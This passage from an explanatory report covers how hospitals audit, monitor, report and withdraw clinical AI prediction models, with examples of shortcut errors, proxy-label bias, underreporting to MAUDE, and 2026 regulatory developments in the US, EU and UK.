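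Next, the auditors map the path from the X-ray to the treatment, list the ways it could go wrong, and rank these by severity and frequency. The hip audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning possible injury or death for severity and several times a day for frequency. Auditors often add a third score for how likely staff are to catch the failure in time. The hip audit left it out because staff could not easily detect most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same score. Auditors use the ranking to decide what to examine first, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety.

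The auditors then collect the model's version history, descriptions of its data, earlier test results and a set of cases with known answers. They rarely get the model's code, but they can learn most of what they need by submitting new cases and examining the outputs. The training data matter less than one might expect, because a network can make almost no errors on them and still do badly in use.

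Testing starts with reading the errors one at a time, next to cases the model got right. The reviewer looks for features the errors share and for surprising errors, such as an obvious fracture the model missed. In the hip audit, abnormal bones and joints recurred among the errors, including hips deformed by Paget's disease, a disorder of bone growth. The dataset did not record which hips were abnormal, so this finding led to another round of labelling. The model was wrong about 50% of the abnormal hips, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

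Whether a reviewer spots such a pattern depends on the group's share of the errors, which can be far larger than its share of the patients. If, to invent a figure, 1% of the X-rays showed abnormal hips, their share of the errors would be

$$\frac{1\% \times 50\%}{2.5\%} = 20\%$$

and a reviewer who read 50 errors would see about ten of them. In the earlier invented example of a rare subgroup, 100 errors included only about three from the affected patients.

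A pattern found this way is only a hypothesis, since anyone who compares enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. To test it, the auditor can select new cases from the suspect group. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of 20 new X-rays of abnormal hips. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate on such hips runs from about 27% to 73%, so even the lower end is more than ten times the overall error rate. If abnormal hips made up 1% of X-rays, a random sample would need about 2,000 images to include 20 of them.

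Selected cases can also help identify the cause. An auditor who suspects a model relies on the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray can move or cover the marker and see whether the prediction changes. Liu and colleagues cite similar tests, which showed that markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a covid-19 detector.

In the last stage, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can add human checks, standardise how staff take the images, exclude some patients or withdraw the model. The hip model's auditors called for closer monitoring of false alarms in deformed hips, and suggested excluding patients with deformed hips if the failure was confirmed. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise these patients before the model runs, and it can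 leave them with worse care.

### Faults that a dashboard would count as successes

A dashboard compares predictions with an outcome label chosen in advance, but an auditor can ask whether that label was the right one. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for additional care. They studied 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital and found that the algorithm used health spending as a proxy for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients.

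Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 a year on one patient and $6,000 on another who is just as ill. A model that predicts both amounts exactly shows no error on a dashboard that tracks spending, but it ranks the second patient as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the algorithm's scores with how ill the patients were.

Audits can also reveal shortcuts, such as reliance on chest tubes, that monitoring for change would miss because they have been present since the first day. But auditors need known errors to examine, and Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals do not routinely establish the right answer for every case once a model is in use. Auditors may then have to rely on incident registers and user complaints, which include only the errors that somebody noticed.

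### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures on practice come from an annual survey of American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. These hospitals gave the following answers about checking it.

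| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after deployment | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models had risen since 2023, from 63% for accuracy and from 44% for bias. Few hospitals said they checked none. Most of the remainder said they did not know, including 18% of hospitals when asked about monitoring after deployment. That is worrying because the respondent was the person the hospital considered best informed about its software.

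These figures probably make hospitals look more careful than they are. Only 51% of those surveyed responded, and a hospital that computes an AUC once a year gives the same answer as one that reviews individual errors every week. The figures also depend on what is counted. A University of Minnesota brief on the 2023 data reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, while Chang and colleagues, using a broader count, report 80% and 73% for the same year. The Minnesota researchers may have counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, since those shares are close to the lower figures.

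Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and those that used it were less likely to evaluate it locally. According to the University of Minnesota, hospitals with fewer resources tend to buy ready-made models, while many richer ones can design their own and test them in-house. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, though its survey also counted software outside the electronic record.

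### Why wrong predictions go unreported

American hospitals and manufacturers report device problems to MAUDE, a database run by the FDA. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) explains why the database misses most errors by AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors, nurses and patients do not have to report anything.

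A sepsis model may give a low score to a patient who has sepsis. If a nurse notices the patient's condition and treatment starts in time, the hospital has no injury to report. If nobody notices and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and staff may never check the score. Even if they do, a single case can't show that the model was wrong, because one in 20 patients correctly given a 5% risk of sepsis will have it. Sánchez remarks of the first Epic sepsis model that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge calibration across a population.

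The reports that do arrive often lack detail. Price cites a 2025 study by Boris Babic and colleagues of the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most error descriptions were just "malfunction". Manufacturers submit almost 97% of all MAUDE reports. Nearly a third arrive late, and most of the late ones are more than six months overdue. Another study that Price cites found that most reports about AI devices concerned technical faults, but problems with how people used the device were four times as likely to have harmed a patient.

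Recalls show that the system does catch some faults. In a study by Branden Lee and colleagues, which Price also cites, about 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of FDA clearance. Common reasons included software faults, poor fit with clinical routines and worse results in practice than in development. The figure is a share of recalls, so it does not show how many devices are faulty. A shortcut that lowers one group's predicted risk without obviously injuring anyone could go years without prompting a recall.

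Voluntary channels can collect some of what MAUDE leaves out. In August 2026, ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety organisation, extended its problem-reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and covers all kinds of AI, including software that writes clinical notes, so it is weak evidence about the error rate of prediction models. The large share of unsure answers is more informative, because most respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

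### The rules in late 2026

The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026 and more than 1,600 by December, but many clinical prediction models are not among them. American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, broadly where clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. The FDA changed its interpretation of this exclusion between its 2019 draft guidance and its 2022 final guidance, and revised it again in January 2026. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a model that came with its record system, or that the duty to report device problems covers that model.

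In late 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It then hired ECRI to help. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported the contract on 18 November, after ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, mentioned it at a conference. ECRI (2026) says it will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals, publish a web-based monitoring tool and test selected devices in its laboratory. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, the full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028.

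Further American rules may follow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

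The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts more of the duty to act on hospitals. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs independent assessment. Manufacturers must monitor high-risk systems after sale. Hospitals must monitor them too, and must suspend any system they have reason to think is dangerous and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. These duties do not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Meanwhile, manufacturers must follow the EU's existing device rules on surveillance and serious incidents.

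The United Kingdom has no general AI law and regulates medical software as a device. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

### Accepting more uncertainty at approval

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other new content. Such a device might answer open-ended questions from a doctor or patient, so no test before approval can cover everything it might be asked. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

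The argument for this exchange applies to prediction models too:

1. Tests before approval cannot find every failure, and longer tests keep useful devices from patients.
2. If a device fails after approval, someone will notice.
3. That person will report the failure.
4. An investigator will trace it to the model.
5. Someone with the power to stop the model will do so before the harm outweighs the benefit of earlier access.
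6. Therefore, regulators can approve devices on less evidence if monitoring follows.

The first premise is sound, because rare and late errors escape even large studies. The exchange can also be worthwhile without perfect monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device has a 90% chance of working, in which case it prevents 100 deaths a year, and a 10% chance of a hidden fault, in which case it causes 200 deaths a year. A further year of testing would reveal the fault for certain. Approving the device now prevents an expected 0.9 × 100 = 90 deaths during that year. If the fault exists and monitoring takes T years to stop it, the expected cost is

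$$0.1 \times 200 \times T = 20T \text{ deaths}$$

Early approval is better if the hospital or regulator withdraws a faulty device within four and a half years. If monitoring takes one year to find the fault, the benefit is more than four times the harm. If nobody finds the fault in ten years of use, the expected harm is 200 deaths, more than twice the benefit.

So the argument depends on T, which requires the second to fifth premises all to hold. In another invented example, a model makes 1,000 harmful errors a year across 200 hospitals. Staff notice 20% of them and report a quarter of those, and 40% of the reports contain enough detail to implicate the model. The regulator receives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 20 useful reports, and most hospitals have sent none. The real rates are unknown, but the near-absence of voluntary reports suggests that staff report few of the errors they notice,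 and the entries containing only the word "malfunction" suggest that few reports have enough detail.

The premises are most plausible when harm appears quickly and staff can see its cause, as when software crashes or flags half the patients on a ward. They are least plausible when a model relies on a shortcut, such as using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. The model misses collapsed lungs in patients without tubes, who are then diagnosed a little later, with no unusual event for staff to notice. A regulator that accepts less evidence when approving such a model gives up one of the few chances to find the fault.

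Supporters of the exchange can reply that approval already catches less than their opponents suppose. Price cites a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, in which performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third of the devices and by age for fewer than a quarter. Manufacturers also bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one, and the resemblance can be loose. For example, an AI system for breast MRI once served as the precedent for one that looks for abnormalities on CT scans of the brain. These weaknesses are a good reason to improve the monitoring of devices already in use, but they do not justify lowering the evidence required for approval further before that monitoring exists.

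### Targeted monitoring

Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, agree that devices need monitoring after approval but would limit it to those that are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm. They call a device unpredictable if it gives different outputs for the same input, either at once or after some time. They would leave all other devices to existing safety procedures.

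One proposal for a device that adapts to new data is periodic revalidation. The hospital reruns the manufacturer's original test cases and checks that the outputs are still acceptable, at intervals that lengthen if the device proves stable. This takes little work because the cases already have labels. For a device whose design makes its outputs vary, the proposal is continuous monitoring of errors and safety events. Hospitals that use the same device would send summary results to a shared registry, which could reveal unusual results at one hospital.

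The main argument for limiting the scope is cost. The FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand its own monitoring significantly, and a former commissioner, Robert Califf, has said that the agency cannot oversee AI in use by itself. If every device needed elaborate checks, AI would be affordable for well-funded hospitals but not for small ones. Coleman and Pencina also expect manufacturers to take part willingly, because they could be sued if a failure injures patients.

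But their definition of the problem leaves out most of the failures described so far. A fixed network that relies on chest tubes or a scanner's mark always gives the same output for the same X-ray, so it is predictable in their sense. Rerunning its original test cases would give the original results each time, even if the hospital had replaced its scanners or its patients had changed. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own cases to a revalidation, and revalidating a fixed model would have to rely mainly on those cases. The selection rule would also need to cover any model that could cause serious harm, whether or not its outputs vary.

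Cost remains a serious objection to any wider scheme. Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 for validating a kidney model and integrating it into one health system, compared with more than $215,000 for building it from scratch. Insurers rarely pay for monitoring. A small rural hospital may have neither the money nor anyone trained to read the results. Its patients are also often the least like those in the training data, because developers collect data more easily from large academic centres. Approving models in exchange for monitoring would then shift risk towards the hospitals least able to detect it.

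Shared services could reduce the burden. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes programmes from the American College of Radiology that help departments test models on local images and track their performance. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals share performance data. Voluntary reporting has never had such funding, which would support the second and third premises.

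### When a supplier changes the underlying model

Many generative devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may supply and update. The device's manufacturer can also change its instructions to the model, the documents it consults or the filters on its answers. A device that a hospital audits in March may therefore be different by June, even if the hospital has installed nothing. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 85% of those hospitals used products from third-party developers. Much of this software drafts notes or messages and makes no diagnosis, but devices that estimate a patient's risk can also change after an audit.

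National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the device built on it. The discussion paper also proposes grading devices by how much they do without human involvement and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Before approval, a device would go through a "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors are trained. FDA (2026) describes this as benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The discussion paper is not binding, or even draft guidance, and its comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

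Periodic revalidation works much better for this problem than for fixed models. If a hospital submits the same 200 cases every month, the patients and scanners cannot have changed, so a clear shift in the answers must come from the device. Some answers will vary by chance, so the hospital has to run each case several times at the start to learn how much they normally vary. A contract that requires the supplier to announce changes in advance would let the hospital run the cases before the new version reaches patients. The predetermined change control plans described earlier cover a manufacturer's changes to its own device, but a manufacturer can't easily plan for changes its supplier has not yet disclosed.

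### Who can switch a model off

The fifth premise holds only if someone has the authority to act. At the conference where he disclosed the FDA contract, Schabacker urged hospitals to settle this before they buy a device. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding a single output, suspending the device across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. A nurse or doctor must be able to make the first on the spot. The other two require a named person who can be reached at night and has access to the evidence.

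In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Two thirds had a dedicated committee or task force. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but being accountable for evaluating a model is different from having the power to suspend it, which the survey's figures do not cover. The University of Michigan could switch off its sepsis alert within weeks of the first covid-19 cases because it had a committee that could make that decision.

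Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing on "hard stop" thresholds in advance. If performance falls below a threshold, the hospital withdraws the model at once. This works well for faults with a clear sign, such as missing inputs or a tenfold rise in alerts. It is risky for a measure that treatment can change, such as PPV, because the hospital could withdraw a model whose alerts were preventing the outcome. A fall in PPV should instead trigger an audit with a short deadline, and the hospital can suspend the model during the audit if the possible harm is severe.

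Withdrawing a model can itself harm patients if staff have come to depend on it, so the hospital should plan and practise working without it. The hospital should also report the fault to the manufacturer and regulator, even if its own staff caught every error in time. Another hospital may use the same model without the nurse or second reader who prevented the harm.
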